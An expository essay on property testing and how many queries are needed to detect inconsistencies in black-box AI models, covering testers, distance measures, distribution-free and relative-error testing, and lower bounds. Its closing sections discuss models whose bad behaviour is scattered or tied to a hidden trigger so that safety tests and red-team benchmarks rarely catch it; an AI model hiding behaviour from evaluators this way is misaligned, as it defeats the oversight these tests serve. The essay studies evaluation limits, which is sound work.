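# Property Testing and the Number of Queries Needed to Detect Inconsistency in Black-Box Models

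## What a consistency test of a black-box model can decide

Property testing is the branch of theoretical computer science that studies how much one can learn about a very large object from a very small part of it. The object is usually a function that one can evaluate at any chosen input but cannot read in full. A property tester looks at a few of the function's values and tries to determine whether the function obeys a given rule or would need many changes to obey it. The field grew out of work on checking computer programs. Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, dates its unofficial beginning to a 1993 paper by Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld. A few years later, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron, in *Property Testing and its connection to Learning and Approximation*, stated the general problem of deciding whether a function has property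 P or is far from every function that has P.

A black-box model is an AI model that one can question but not look inside. It accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, and for many of them nobody knows the correct answer. An evaluator can still ask related questions and check whether the answers are consistent with each other.

### Contradictions without an answer key

Suppose a forecasting model takes an event and a date and returns the probability that the event will have happened by that date. It gives a 40% probability of a crewed landing on Mars by the end of 2035, but only 30% by the end of 2040. Any future with a landing by 2035 is also a future with a landing by 2040, so the second probability cannot be lower than the first. We can therefore tell that the model has made a mistake, even though nobody knows the right probability for either date, and we don't need to know anything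 about space flight to do so.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this observation into a general method. They build a consistency rule from two conditions, P on the inputs and Q on the answers, such that whenever some inputs satisfy P, the true answers to them must satisfy Q, whatever those true answers are. A model f is consistent if, for all inputs,

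P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

In the running example, P holds when x₁ and x₂ name the same event and x₁ has the earlier date. Q holds when the first probability is no higher than the second. A person can check both conditions without knowing any correct answer. A violation is a set of inputs that satisfies P but for which the model's answers don't satisfy Q.

Since the true answers satisfy Q and the model's do not, at least one of the model's answers must be wrong, but the test does not show which. The figure for 2035 may be too high, the figure for 2040 too low, or both may be off. Sometimes the answers also show how large the error must be. If the model gives 40% for 2035 and 30% for 2040, at least one answer must be wrong by five percentage points or more, because two smaller errors could not account for the ten-point gap.

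Passing a consistency test does not show that a model is correct. A model that answers 50% to every question never breaks the date rule but is useless as a forecaster. Although consistency is a much weaker requirement than correctness, it is still hard to establish, because a single counterexample among the unchecked inputs would refute it. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems in general, arguing that testing can show their behaviour to be incorrect but cannot prove it correct. Property testing quantifies the evidence that a run of successful checks provides.

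All this assumes that the rule holds without exception and that the model always gives the same answer to the same question. Because of the first assumption, Fluri and colleagues mostly keep to "hard" rules and accept that they may find fewer errors that way. The second does not hold for many language models, which choose their words partly at random and could answer 40% and then 30% to an identical question, but it is simplest to begin with a model whose answers stay fixed.

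### Queries, distance and testers

A model with fixed answers is a mathematical function, which can be thought of as a table with one answer for each input. A million events and a thousand dates give a table of a billion entries. A query reads one entry, such as the 40% the model returns for the Mars question for 2035. Comparing the answers for two dates takes two queries.

The distance of a function from a rule is the smallest share of its answers that one would have to change for the rule to hold everywhere. If a model's answers for ten successive years rise steadily except for one spike, correcting the spike repairs the whole list, and the distance is 1/10. A function is ε-far from the rule if its distance is at least ε, so this list is 0.05-far from consistent but not 0.2-far. Cybenko, Ackerman and Lintilhac (2024), in *TEL'M*, carry the definition over to language models. For a model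 L, a property P and a distribution D of the prompts that users are likely to send, L is ε-far from having P when

min over all h with property P of Pr[h(x) ≠ L(x)] ≥ ε, with x drawn from D.

The nearest function with the property need not be another model of the same architecture. Distance measures how many answers would have to change, and it may be a poor guide to how hard it would be to train a model to give the changed answers.

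A tester for a rule is a randomised procedure that queries a function and accepts or rejects it. It must accept every function that obeys the rule and reject every function that is ε-far from the rule, with probability at least 2/3 in each case. The 2/3 is a convention, since repeating the test and taking a majority vote quickly reduces the error. A natural tester for the date rule repeatedly picks an event and two dates at random, and rejects if the model ever gives the later date a lower probability than the earlier one.

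That tester has one-sided error because it rejects a model only after finding a violation, so it never rejects a consistent one. Some rules can't be tested this way with a small set of answers. For example, a rule might require that the model give more than 50% to at most half of all questions. No small set of answers can prove that a model breaks this rule, so a tester has to estimate the share from a sample. Such a tester has two-sided error, since an unlucky sample will sometimes lead it to reject a model that obeys the rule.

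Testers also differ in when they choose their queries. An adaptive tester that reads a surprisingly high 60% for 2031 can query the years just after, where a fall is most likely to show up. A non-adaptive tester chooses all its queries before seeing any answers. For some rules, adaptivity saves almost no queries. One example is monotonicity for functions with n yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, which requires that switching an input from no to yes never switches the output from yes to no. Roughgarden describes a non-adaptive tester that needs about √n queries, and in 2015 nobody could rule out an adaptive one that needed only about log n. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) have since ruled it out in *Boolean function monotonicity testing*, showing that adaptive testers need at least on the order of n^(1/2−c) queries, for any constant c above zero.

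The query complexity of a rule is the number of queries that the best tester needs on the worst function. Suppose the rule is that every answer must lie between 0% and 100%. If 1% of the answers break it, 110 random queries all miss them with probability 0.99¹¹⁰, or about 0.33, so 110 queries are enough for ε = 0.01, whether the model accepts a million different questions or a trillion. This is the best case in property testing, where the number of queries depends only on ε. Many rules require considerably more queries.

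### Existence, violation rate and distance

An evaluator who asks how inconsistent a model is could be asking whether it has a violation anywhere, how often a particular check finds one, or how many answers would have to change to remove every violation. The following lists show how much these can differ. Each list gives a model's answers about one event for the ends of ten successive years. The first check compares the answers for two neighbouring years (nine possible pairs), and the second compares the answers for any two years (45 possible pairs).

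| Answers, in % | Any violation? | Violation rate, neighbouring years | Violation rate, any two years | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 8, 12, 15, 60, 20, 24, 27, 30, 33 | yes | 1/9 | 5/45 | 0.1 |
| 30, 31, 32, 33, 34, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | yes | 1/9 | 25/45 | 0.5 |
| 12, 10, 16, 14, 20, 18, 24, 22, 28, 26 | yes | 5/9 | 5/45 | 0.5 |

Whether a violation exists has the same answer in every row, so it is not very informative. The violation rate depends on both the model and the check. In the second list, a comparison of neighbouring years nearly always passes, although half the answers need changing. If the same pattern covered a thousand dates, the neighbouring check would find a violation once in 999 tries, and the distance, which is the fraction of answers that need changing, would still be one half. In the third list, the neighbouring check is much the better of the two.

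The violation rate is the easiest of these quantities to estimate because it is an average over random checks. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that Cybenko and colleagues use for measuring accuracy, ln(2/α)/(2ε²) independent samples are enough to estimate it within ε of the truth with confidence 1 − α (here ε is a margin of error, not a distance). An estimate within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes 738 checks. Inferring the distance from the violation rate requires a separate theorem for each pairing of a rule with a check, and much of property testing consists of proving such theorems.

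Roughgarden gives an example for the rule about n yes-or-no inputs. Each check picks a random setting of the inputs, then compares the outputs with one of the inputs off and on. By the theorem, if the function is ε-far from the rule, a single check finds a violation with probability at least ε/n. With 50 inputs and a distance of 0.1, that probability is at least 1/500. It follows that a violation rate below ε/n guarantees a distance below ε. Without such a theorem, a low violation rate may only mean that the evaluator chose the wrong pairs to compare, as in the second list.

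### Inconsistent models that are close to consistent

The definition of a tester sets requirements only for functions that obey the rule and functions that are ε-far from it. If a function breaks the rule but is closer than ε, either verdict counts as correct (Roughgarden).

In the worst case, no test that uses few queries can determine whether a model contains any violation at all, so a definition that allows few queries has to let the tester accept some inconsistent models. Suppose one model answers 30% to all of its billion questions, and a second model differs only in answering 20% for one event at one date in the middle of the range. The first model obeys the date rule and the second does not. A tester that never queries the altered entry gets the same answers from both and cannot tell them apart. If the alteration could be anywhere, a tester with q queries finds it with probability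 of about q in a billion. The tester must accept the first model with probability at least 2/3, so when it misses the altered entry, it can reject the second with probability at most 1/3. To reject the second model with probability 2/3, it therefore has to find the entry at least half the time, which takes roughly half a billion queries.

A capable model with rare violations falls between consistent and ε-far from consistent. Say a forecasting model has a billion possible inputs and correcting a thousand answers would make it consistent. Its distance from consistency is then at most one in a million, so a tester with ε = 0.01 is correct whether it accepts or rejects. A one-sided tester that makes 500 uniformly random queries has less than a one in a thousand chance of hitting any of the thousand bad answers, so it will almost certainly accept. From this the evaluator can conclude only that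 the distance is probably below 0.01, which allows nearly ten million bad answers. If the tester does find a violation, that still proves an error, but it is not guaranteed to find one.

Cybenko and colleagues remark that this in-between region may contain a large share of all possible models. Strong models seem to fall there normally. Fluri and colleagues found that a chess engine far above human level rarely contradicted itself, though some of its contradictions were severe. An evaluator can lower ε until the region no longer contains the model, but the number of queries needed rises at least in proportion to 1/ε. A tolerant tester must also accept functions that break the rule slightly, so acceptance has a definite meaning for nearly consistent models, but the tester does not find their violations.

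### Work that connects the two fields

Fluri and colleagues describe their method as a form of metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique that runs a program several times and checks whether the results satisfy a logical relation. They leave open whether anyone can detect important inconsistencies efficiently. Property testing has tools for this kind of question.

Cybenko and colleagues explicitly applied those tools to language models. They separate simple properties, such as accuracy, which are measured by scoring each response on its own and averaging the scores, from compound properties, such as the date rule, which have meaning only across several related prompts. *Research Report* (2024), a paper for the LangSec security workshop, presents a new tester for monotonicity and a small application of it to a classifier of malicious PDF files, with results described as preliminary.

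Czumaj and Sohler (2025), in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, let the tester read individual weights of a neural network, and they measure distance partly by how many weights would have to change. For simple networks, they can test whether the network computes a nearly constant function using a number of queries that does not grow with the network's size. Someone who can only query the model and see its answers cannot use such a test. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, considers whether an evaluator can measure a black-box model's accuracy when its developer may have trained it on the test questions. If the evaluator sees only the answers to those questions, this is possible only when a small number of inputs makes up most of the use. Letting the evaluator ask the model further questions helps in some other cases, through techniques from early work on program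 checking.

*Property Testing AI* (Lintilhac, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Dartmouth College, makes the broadest case for the connection. It argues that AI evaluation lacks standard and rigorous methods, and proposes sorting the properties of AI systems by what it takes to test them. The resulting classes (simple, compound, higher-order, data-relation and architecture-utility) overlap, and they cover properties such as accuracy, fairness, robustness, monotonicity and privacy. Four case studies support the claim that confidence intervals and independent random sampling are not enough to test the more complex properties. Two of them use property testing. In the third, Lintilhac reinterprets membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data, as property tests. The fourth uses adversarial risk analysis to judge the overall risk of models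 that handle both text and images. It is open to doubt whether property testing unifies all of this, as the thesis proposes, because the fourth study relies on another discipline.

A simple calculation confirms the narrower claim about sampling for the date rule. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 questions independently from a model that covers a million events. These form about half a million pairs, and each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of concerning the same event, so the evaluator gets about 0.5 usable comparisons on average. If the evaluator instead picks events and asks about each one with two different dates, the same 1,000 queries give 500 comparisons.

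## Choosing the input distribution, the kind of access and the measure of distance

The number of queries a test needs depends on the rule being tested, whether the evaluator can choose the questions, which questions count most, and how the evaluator measures a model's distance from consistency. Changing any of the last three can turn a test that needs few queries into one that needs too many to be practical.

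### Random samples, active testing and free queries

A tester with sample access sees the model's answers only on randomly drawn inputs. An evaluator who has a log of past questions and answers but cannot query the model has only sample access. Most property testing assumes query access, which lets the tester ask about any input.

*Active Property Testing* (Balcan, Blais and colleagues, 2011) studies a case in between. An active tester first collects a large pool of inputs without answers, then requests answers for a few of them. It cannot make up inputs. In medical diagnosis, for example, researchers can run an expensive test on any patient in a database, but they can't ask whether the patient would still have the disease at a different age. An AI model does answer invented questions, so an evaluator doesn't have to accept this restriction. The restriction may still be sensible, because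 an inconsistency between two garbled questions may not matter.

In one definition, the tester draws s inputs at random and asks for the answers to q of them. If q equals s, this is sample access. If s is unlimited and every input can be drawn, the tester can in effect query any input. In active testing, s can be polynomial in the input size, and only q counts toward the tester's complexity.

Active testing can require far fewer labels than sample access. Suppose a model labels every day in a long historical record as recession or no recession, and the rule allows at most d recessions. A tester with sample access needs on the order of √d labels, while the active tester of Balcan and colleagues needs about 1/ε⁴, however large d is. It looks at pairs of days that lie very close together and estimates how often the two labels differ. At most d recessions have at most 2d boundaries, so a close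 pair rarely straddles one. Balcan and colleagues also prove the converse, that a labelling with few such differences is close to one with at most d recessions. An active tester can search its pool for close pairs and request labels only for those, whereas a tester with sample access must label every day it draws and wait for two to land near each other by chance.

For other rules, active testing needs many more answers than testing with free queries. A halfspace is a function that outputs yes when a weighted sum of its n inputs exceeds a threshold, as in a simple credit-scoring rule. With free queries, the number needed to test whether a function is a halfspace does not depend on n. When the inputs follow a bell curve, Balcan and colleagues show that an active tester needs at least about n^(1/3) answers and a tester with sample access needs at least about √n.

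The date rule benefits from active testing because it is a separate rule for each event. To apply their theorem, we first simplify the model's answers to yes or no, according to whether the probability is above 50%. The rule then requires that once the answer for an event is yes, it stays yes for all later dates. If a fixed number of answers is enough to test one event, the theorem gives an active tester for a million events that needs more answers only by a factor that depends on ε. With sample access, the number of answers has to grow with the square root of the number of events. Suppose one model picks yes or no at random for each event and keeps that answer for all dates, which is consistent, while another picks again at random for every date. The two look identical until the sample contains two dates for the same event, which takes on the order of 1,000 samples for a million events.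 Simplifying the answers hides the contradiction about Mars, since 40% and 30% both become no, but repeating the test with a threshold of 35% would recover it.

### Which rules a log of random answers can test

Blais and Yoshida (2018), in *A Characterization of Constant-Sample Testable Properties*, determined exactly which rules can be tested with a constant number of random samples. For yes-or-no functions, these are essentially the rules that depend only on the share of yes answers in each of a fixed number of groups of inputs. "Essentially" means that for every ε there is a rule P′ of this kind that every function obeying the original rule P also obeys, and that no function ε-far from P obeys.

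For example, a tester can divide the dates in the single-event date rule into 100 consecutive blocks. A consistent model answers no throughout the early blocks and yes throughout the later ones, with at most one mixed block in between. Conversely, if the share of yes answers in each block follows this pattern, correcting the one mixed block makes the model consistent, so its distance is at most 0.01. The tester can therefore estimate these shares from random samples and ignore how individual answers relate to each other. Blais and Yoshida extend this method to any fixed number of ordered inputs, but it fails for n yes-or-no inputs when n can grow.

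It also fails for a simple rule about negation, that the model must give opposite answers to "Will X happen?" and "Will X not happen?". One model picks its answer about X at random and gives the opposite answer to the negation, while another picks both answers at random and so breaks the rule for about half of all events. In any large group of questions chosen in advance, both models answer yes about half the time, so the shares cannot distinguish them. A log of random answers is again of little use until it contains both questions about the same event. An evaluator who can choose the queries can ask the second model both questions about ten events, and has less than a one in a thousand chance of missing every violation.

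One half of the characterisation is easy to prove, since a tester can estimate each group's share directly. For the other half, Blais and Yoshida take any tester that uses a constant number of samples and consider the probability that it accepts each possible set of labelled inputs. They use a regularity lemma, a tool for approximating a large network by a few uniform blocks, to show that the inputs fall into a bounded number of groups whose members the tester treats nearly alike. The bound is doubly exponential in the number of samples.

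Dwork and Tankala (2026), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, found another description, which also covers testers whose number of samples grows with the size of the input. Any tester that uses m samples can be replaced by one that counts agreements with a fixed collection of functions. Before seeing any answers, the evaluator lists some "good" and some "bad" functions, at most 2^O(m) in total. The evaluator then draws on the order of m samples and accepts if more good functions than bad ones agree with every sampled answer. No analysis of randomly sampled answers can succeed with substantially fewer samples. The method is impractical even for a few hundred samples, because the lists would be far too long.

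In the earlier result, working out which group an input belongs to could take exponential time, even when the right groups exist. Dwork and Tankala also prove that if a small circuit can carry out the original test, a reasonably small circuit can sort the inputs into suitable groups, provided the number of samples is small.

### Testing under an unknown distribution

So far every input has counted equally, but users ask some questions far more often than others. Suppose the forecasting model covers a million events, and 90% of users' questions are about 1,000 events in the news, spread evenly over the dates. Suppose also that half the model's answers about those 1,000 events need changing and all its other answers are fine. The distance is 0.0005 if all inputs count equally, but 0.45 if they are weighted by how often users ask them. A tester that draws events uniformly and uses ε = 0.01 may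 well accept this model, although nearly half the answers that users receive need changing.

The remedy is to measure distance under D, the distribution of questions that users ask, as in the definition by Cybenko and colleagues. An evaluator can rarely write D down, but can often sample from it by picking questions at random from a usage log. Distribution-free testing covers this situation. In Glasner and Servedio's (2007) definition, from *Distribution-Free Testing Lower Bounds for Basic Boolean Functions*, the tester can query any input and can also draw random inputs from D. For every D, it must meet the usual requirements of a tester, with distance measured under D.

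Some rules need few extra queries to test in the distribution-free setting. A function f on strings of n bits is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y, where both additions are modulo 2. Glasner and Servedio report that the number of queries needed to test linearity depends only on ε in both the distribution-free and uniform settings. If a function is close to linear over all inputs, a tester can use self-correction, which works out the right value at one input from the values at other, random inputs. The tester can therefore find the nearby linear function's value at any input drawn from D and compare it with the actual value.

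For monotonicity over n yes-or-no inputs, by contrast, about √n queries are enough under the uniform distribution, but a distribution-free tester needs a number that grows exponentially with n. The theorem that links distance to violations between neighbouring inputs applies when all inputs have equal weight. An unknown D can put its weight on a few scattered inputs, and the answers at those inputs and their neighbours may then look entirely consistent. The date rule for one event avoids this problem because dates form a single line, and a distribution-free tester needs only on the order of log(m)/ε queries for m dates.

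Glasner and Servedio show how an unknown distribution can hide violations of another simple rule, the conjunction. A conjunction is a function that answers yes exactly when every condition on some list holds, as when an office approves applications that include all the required documents and rejects the rest. Suppose application a lacks one set of documents, b lacks another set, and c lacks both. If a conjunction approves a and b, none of the missing documents is required, so it must also approve c. A model that approves a and b but rejects c is therefore not a conjunction.

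Now suppose D is uniform over m such triples, each with its own documents, and the model makes this mistake in every triple. At least one answer in each triple has to change, so the distance under D is at least 1/3. But a tester that draws far fewer than √m applications will probably never see two from the same triple. Free queries hardly help, because drawing c does not reveal how its missing documents are divided between a and b. Glasner and Servedio used this construction to prove that testing for conjunctions takes at least on the order of (n/log n)^(1/5) queries, where n is the number of possible documents. Later work raised this bound to about n^(1/3) and found a tester that matches it, according to *Relative-error testing of conjunctions and decision lists* (Chen, Pires and colleagues, 2025).

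Consistency rules differ in whether a sampled question makes clear what to compare it with. Under the negation rule, the evaluator can take a question from the usage log and write its negation, even if no user ever asked the negated version. With conjunctions, the evaluator would have to guess the other two applications. In either case the result holds only for the D that supplied the samples, so a model that passes this year may fail next year because its users have started asking about other things.

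### Functions that rarely answer yes

An alarm combines 50 yes-or-no warning signs and rings for a million of the roughly 10¹⁵ possible combinations. Adding a warning sign must never silence it. An alarm that never rings obeys this rule and differs from the first alarm on only about one combination in a billion. The first alarm is therefore extremely close to consistent, even if it breaks the rule for most of the combinations that make it ring. A tester with ε = 0.01 could accept it without making any queries.

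Chen, De and colleagues (2024), in *Relative-error monotonicity testing*, proposed measuring distance against the number of inputs on which the function outputs 1. If f⁻¹(1) is the set of those inputs, the relative distance from f to another function g is

rel-dist(f, g) = |f⁻¹(1) △ g⁻¹(1)| / |f⁻¹(1)|,

where △ picks out the inputs on which exactly one of the two functions outputs 1. If the nearest alarm that obeys the rule differs from ours on 300,000 combinations, the ordinary distance is less than one in a billion, but the relative distance is 0.3.

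Random queries would take about a billion attempts to find a single combination that makes the alarm ring, so a relative-error tester also receives random inputs on which the function outputs 1. These might come from a log of past alarms, but the definition requires every ringing combination to be equally likely, and a log contains common combinations more often than rare ones.

The tester for monotonicity picks a random combination that makes the alarm ring, adds one of the missing warning signs and checks whether the alarm still rings. If a monotone alarm rings with k signs missing, it must also ring for all 2^k combinations formed by adding any subset of those signs. So k is at most log₂ N, where N is the number of combinations that make the alarm ring. For our alarm, this limit is about 20. There are therefore few signs to try, and if the relative distance is at least ε, a check finds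 a violation with probability at least ε/(2 log₂ N), or about 1 in 400 for ε = 0.1. If the tester draws a combination with many more signs missing than the limit, it adds a random selection of them instead. Most of the resulting combinations must be silent, because there are far more of them than there are ringing combinations, and a single silent one reveals a violation.

Later papers applied relative error to other rules besides conjunctions. *Testing Juntas and Junta Subclasses with Relative Error* (Chen, Pires and colleagues, 2025) covers k-juntas, functions that depend on at most k of their inputs. *DNF formulas are efficiently testable with relative error* (Chen, Pires and colleagues, 2026) covers s-term DNF formulas, which output yes when at least one of s conjunctions does. The table compares the number of queries under each measure of distance, leaving out constant and most logarithmic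 factors. The number of yes-or-no inputs is n, and the relative-error column counts random positive inputs as well as queries.

| Rule | Uniform distribution | Distribution-free | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | √n for fixed ε | exponential in n | (log N)/ε |
| Conjunction | 1/ε | n^(1/3) for fixed ε | 1/ε |
| k-junta | k/ε | k/ε | k/ε |
| s-term DNF formula | s/ε | n^(1/3) for s = 1 and fixed ε | polynomial in s and 1/ε |
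| Halfspace | polynomial in 1/ε | n for fixed ε | at least log n |

The two figures for monotonicity outside the distribution-free column are close to the best possible. In the 2025 paper that showed how little adaptivity helps, Chen and colleagues also proved that relative-error testing needs at least (log N)^(1−c) queries for any constant c above zero. Their lower bound for the uniform case held at a distance that depended on c, and *A Distance Amplification Lemma for Monotonicity* (2025) extended it to a fixed distance.

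The number of positive inputs matters for monotonicity but not for conjunctions or juntas. In *Relative-error unateness testing*, Chen, Pires and colleagues (2025) found that it also matters for unateness, a weaker rule under which each input variable may push the answer in only one direction, but the tester does not know which. They suggest that the difference may arise because conjunctions and juntas are defined by how the function can be written down, while monotonicity is defined by how its outputs behave. Whether this holds more generally is an open question.

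Halfspaces are the exception in the table, because the number of queries needed to test them goes from constant to growing with n under relative error. Chen, De and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Halfspaces are hard to test with relative error*, using functions that output 1 only near a hidden central input. A small number of positive examples leaves the centre uncertain, and a tester that doesn't know the centre cannot find the inputs where a halfspace and a suitable imitation differ.

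The same group found testers that need far fewer queries when the inputs follow a bell curve (*Sublinear-query relative-error testing of halfspaces*, Chen, De and colleagues, 2026). If the tester knows the probability p that the function outputs 1, the number of queries grows only with a power of log(1/p), for fixed ε. If it knows only a lower bound on p, it needs about √n queries. Knowing p is a demanding assumption when outputs of 1 are very rare, because estimating p from random inputs takes at least on the order of 1/p queries.

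### Rare positive answers and rare violations

A function can rarely break a rule and still output 1 often. Suppose the forecasting model, with its answers simplified to yes or no, answers yes to half of all questions, and one answer in a million has to change to make it consistent. The relative distance is then only two in a million, so measuring distance this way makes almost no difference to how hard the violations are to find.

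Relative error helps if violations are common among the positive answers. Suppose a chatbot refuses one request in 10,000, and the rule is that adding a dangerous detail to a refused request must not make the chatbot comply. Under the ordinary measure, the chatbot is within 0.0001 of one that never refuses, which obeys the rule. Its relative distance from obeying the rule could still be 0.3, and an evaluator with a random sample of refused requests could soon find violations by adding details to them. If only one refusal in a million is affected, the sample is of little use.

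Relative-error testing differs from distribution-free testing in which D covers only the refused requests. Chen and colleagues point out in their junta paper that relative distance also counts inputs on which f outputs 0 and g outputs 1. For the chatbot, these are requests that it answers but would refuse if it obeyed the rule. They never appear in a sample of refusals, and a distribution-free tester could ignore them because they have no weight under D. A relative-error tester has to reach them through its own queries.

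An evaluator could try to fit rare violations into the framework by defining a function v that outputs 1 when a pair of questions breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, since v outputs 1 very rarely. The DNF paper by Chen and colleagues mentions fault detection as an application, and a relative-error tester could check whether the violations follow a simple pattern, such as a conjunction of "the event is an election" and "the dates are more than ten years apart". But the tester needs a supply of random violations, which the evaluator lacks. If one random check in a million finds a violation, collecting ten of them takes about ten million checks.

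## How many random checks a given violation rate requires

Suppose that each check of a model independently has probability ε of finding a violation, so that ε is the violation rate. The probability that m checks all miss is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−mε). An evaluator who wants to catch at least one violation with probability 1 − η therefore needs about

m = ln(1/η)/ε

checks. For a 95% chance, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is very close to 3, so the evaluator needs roughly three divided by the violation rate. A violation rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 checks, 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956, and 1 in a million takes 2,995,731. Going from 95% to 99% adds only about half as many checks again, but every tenfold fall in the violation rate makes the test ten times as long.

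Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the same law for safety tests of AI models and adds that finding the first violation takes 1/ε checks on average. An evaluator who runs only that many checks will find no violations about 37% of the time. Each check of the date rule takes two queries, so the three million checks require six million answers, or fewer if the evaluator reuses answers across pairs.

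Three million checks is a large test, but ChatGPT users send that many messages in under two minutes, based on the more than 2.5 billion a day that OpenAI (2025) reported in July. A service that answers a billion questions a day and gets one in a million wrong makes about a thousand mistakes a day. To be 95% confident of catching a failure rate of one in a billion, or about one mistake a day, an evaluator would need three billion checks, equal to three days of the service's traffic.

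The formula also gives an upper bound on the violation rate when n checks find no violations. With 95% confidence, the rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), from the research group of the security company APIsec, applies this bound to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a model responds safely to all 520, the upper bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that fails on one request in 200 would still get a perfect score about 7% of the time.

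### Adaptive queries and violations without a pattern

When violations follow no pattern, an evaluator who chooses each question based on earlier answers does no better than one who samples at random. The usual way to prove such a result is Yao's principle, which Andrew Yao introduced in 1977.

A lower bound on the number of queries must hold for every randomised strategy. Yao's principle lets us prove this by choosing a probability distribution over functions and considering only deterministic strategies. If every deterministic strategy with q queries errs with probability above 1/3 on a function drawn from that distribution, then every randomised strategy with q queries errs with probability above 1/3 on some function.

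Raskhodnikova (2025) proves this with a table in *Sublinear Algorithms*, a lecture course at Boston University. Each row is a function, each column is a deterministic strategy, and each cell records whether the strategy gives the correct answer for the function. A randomised strategy amounts to picking a column at random. Every column is wrong on more than a third of the rows, weighted by the rows' probabilities, so a random column is too, on average. The randomised strategy must therefore be wrong more than a third of the time on at least one row.

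A toy example from the lecture also applies to the rule that every answer must lie between 0% and 100%. A model has a billion entries, divided into a million blocks of 1,000. With probability 1/2, it answers 30% to everything. Otherwise, it answers 120% throughout one randomly chosen block and 30% everywhere else, so one answer in a million violates the rule.

As long as every answer is 30%, a deterministic strategy with fewer than 333,333 queries checks a list of entries fixed in advance. It must accept if it sees only 30%, since otherwise it would reject the good model and be wrong half the time. But its list misses more than two thirds of the blocks, so it also accepts the bad model more than two thirds of the time, and its overall error exceeds 1/3. By Yao's principle, no randomised strategy, even an adaptive one, can succeed with that few queries either.

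In that example, an evaluator who finds one bad answer can easily find the rest of the block. Srivastava scatters the violations with a random hash function, which assigns each input x a number h(x) between 0 and 1. The model gives a bad answer whenever h(x) is below ε. The hash function is drawn from an m-wise independent family, which means that the numbers assigned to any m different inputs are independent and uniformly distributed. Whatever the evaluator has seen so far, the next new input is bad with probability ε, so the probability of finding a bad input in m queries is at most mε. With 10,000 queries and a violation rate of one in a million, it is at most 1%.

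Because the m numbers are independent, checking m different inputs finds a violation with probability exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^m, the same as for random sampling. The model can hide its violations this way without an enormous table. A polynomial with m random coefficients, evaluated in a finite field, is enough, because its values at any m different points are independent.

The argument depends on every answer before the first hit matching what a good model would give. Goldreich (2016), in *Notes for Lower Bounds Techniques*, warns that adaptive queries can be far more powerful when this isn't true. With q yes-or-no queries, an adaptive tester can be up to about 2^q times better than a non-adaptive one at distinguishing two kinds of function. For example, if 20 yes-or-no answers at known inputs encode the position of a violation among a million entries, an adaptive tester can use them to find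 the violation with its 21st query, while a non-adaptive tester has to guess where to look.

### The same law for distance

Everything above starts from a violation rate, but property testing usually measures distance. The number of queries must still grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. *A basic lower bound for property testing* (Fischer, 2024) proves this for every rule that some function obeys and another is far from obeying. If the second function's distance is α, a tester needs at least about α/(3ε) queries. Under the date rule with a thousand dates, a model whose answers fall at every step has distance 0.999, so a tester for ε of one in a million needs at least about 333,000 queries.

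Fischer's proof, which doesn't need Yao's principle, takes the far function and the nearest function that satisfies the rule, and copies some of the far function's answers into the satisfying one. Each copied answer moves the result exactly one step further from the rule, because if fewer changes could restore the rule, they would produce a satisfying function even nearer to the far one. A tester with too few queries rarely checks some of the places where the two functions differ. If the copied answers are in those places, the tester usually gets the same answers it would get from the satisfying function.

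For many rules, testers can reach this limit when ε is small enough. For k-juntas, which are functions that depend on at most k inputs, the usual tester takes on the order of k/ε queries when ε is small. *Classes Testable with $O(1/\epsilon)$ Queries for $\epsilon$ Below an $n$-Independent Threshold* (Bshouty and Haddad, 2026) reduces this to k2^k + 1/ε, up to constant factors. For k = 5, the first term is 160, which is negligible when 1/ε is a million.

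Bshouty and Haddad's tester compares the function with a simplified version of it at about 1/ε points, and it needs the values of the k relevant inputs at each point. Finding these values takes extra queries, so the tester does this for only about log₂(1/ε) random points. It produces the others by adding those points together bit by bit, modulo 2, so twenty random points are enough to produce a million. The same addition gives the relevant values of the new points.

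So when violations are very rare, a complicated rule of this kind may take hardly more queries to test than a simple one, because the number of queries depends almost entirely on how rare the violations are.

### Violations that are rare in tests and common in use

A test may find no violations because its questions differ from those users ask. Srivastava imagines a self-driving car that testers have hardly driven in snow and a customer who lives where it snows all winter. In the general case, a model behaves badly on a set of inputs called the trigger. A test question falls in this set with probability ε, and a user's question with probability δ, which may be much larger. The evaluator wants to estimate the average loss in use, where losses run from 0 to 1 and triggering the bad behaviour raises the expected loss by L.

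A passive evaluator draws m random test questions and sees the answers. For any method of estimation, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

This follows from comparing a safe model with one that has the trigger. Their losses in use differ by at least δL. With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of the m test questions activates the trigger, so the two models give the same answers. The evaluator's estimate for one of the models will then fall on the wrong side of the midpoint between their losses at least half the time, and each time it is off by at least δL/2. For example, with m = 100,000, ε = one in a million, δ = 10% and L = 1, the expected error for that model is at least 2.3 percentage points, when the true difference between the models is 10 points.

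The bound assumes that the evaluator cannot sample users' questions and that the models are identical outside the trigger. Some evidence suggests that test prompts differ from users' questions. Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is weak evidence about deliberate attacks, however, because harmful requests would be expected to differ from ordinary chat.

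An adaptive evaluator can choose any input, including ones that would never come up in a random test. For this case, Srivastava uses the hash function to obtain a lower bound of (εL/4)(1 − mε). This is much smaller, because a randomly scattered trigger is on average just as rare in use as in the test. If ε is one in a million and L = 1, the bound is below one in four million, and an evaluator who guesses that the model is safe will be off by only about one in a million on average. The result shows that an adaptive evaluator cannot find the trigger, but not that missing it makes the estimate of average loss badly wrong.

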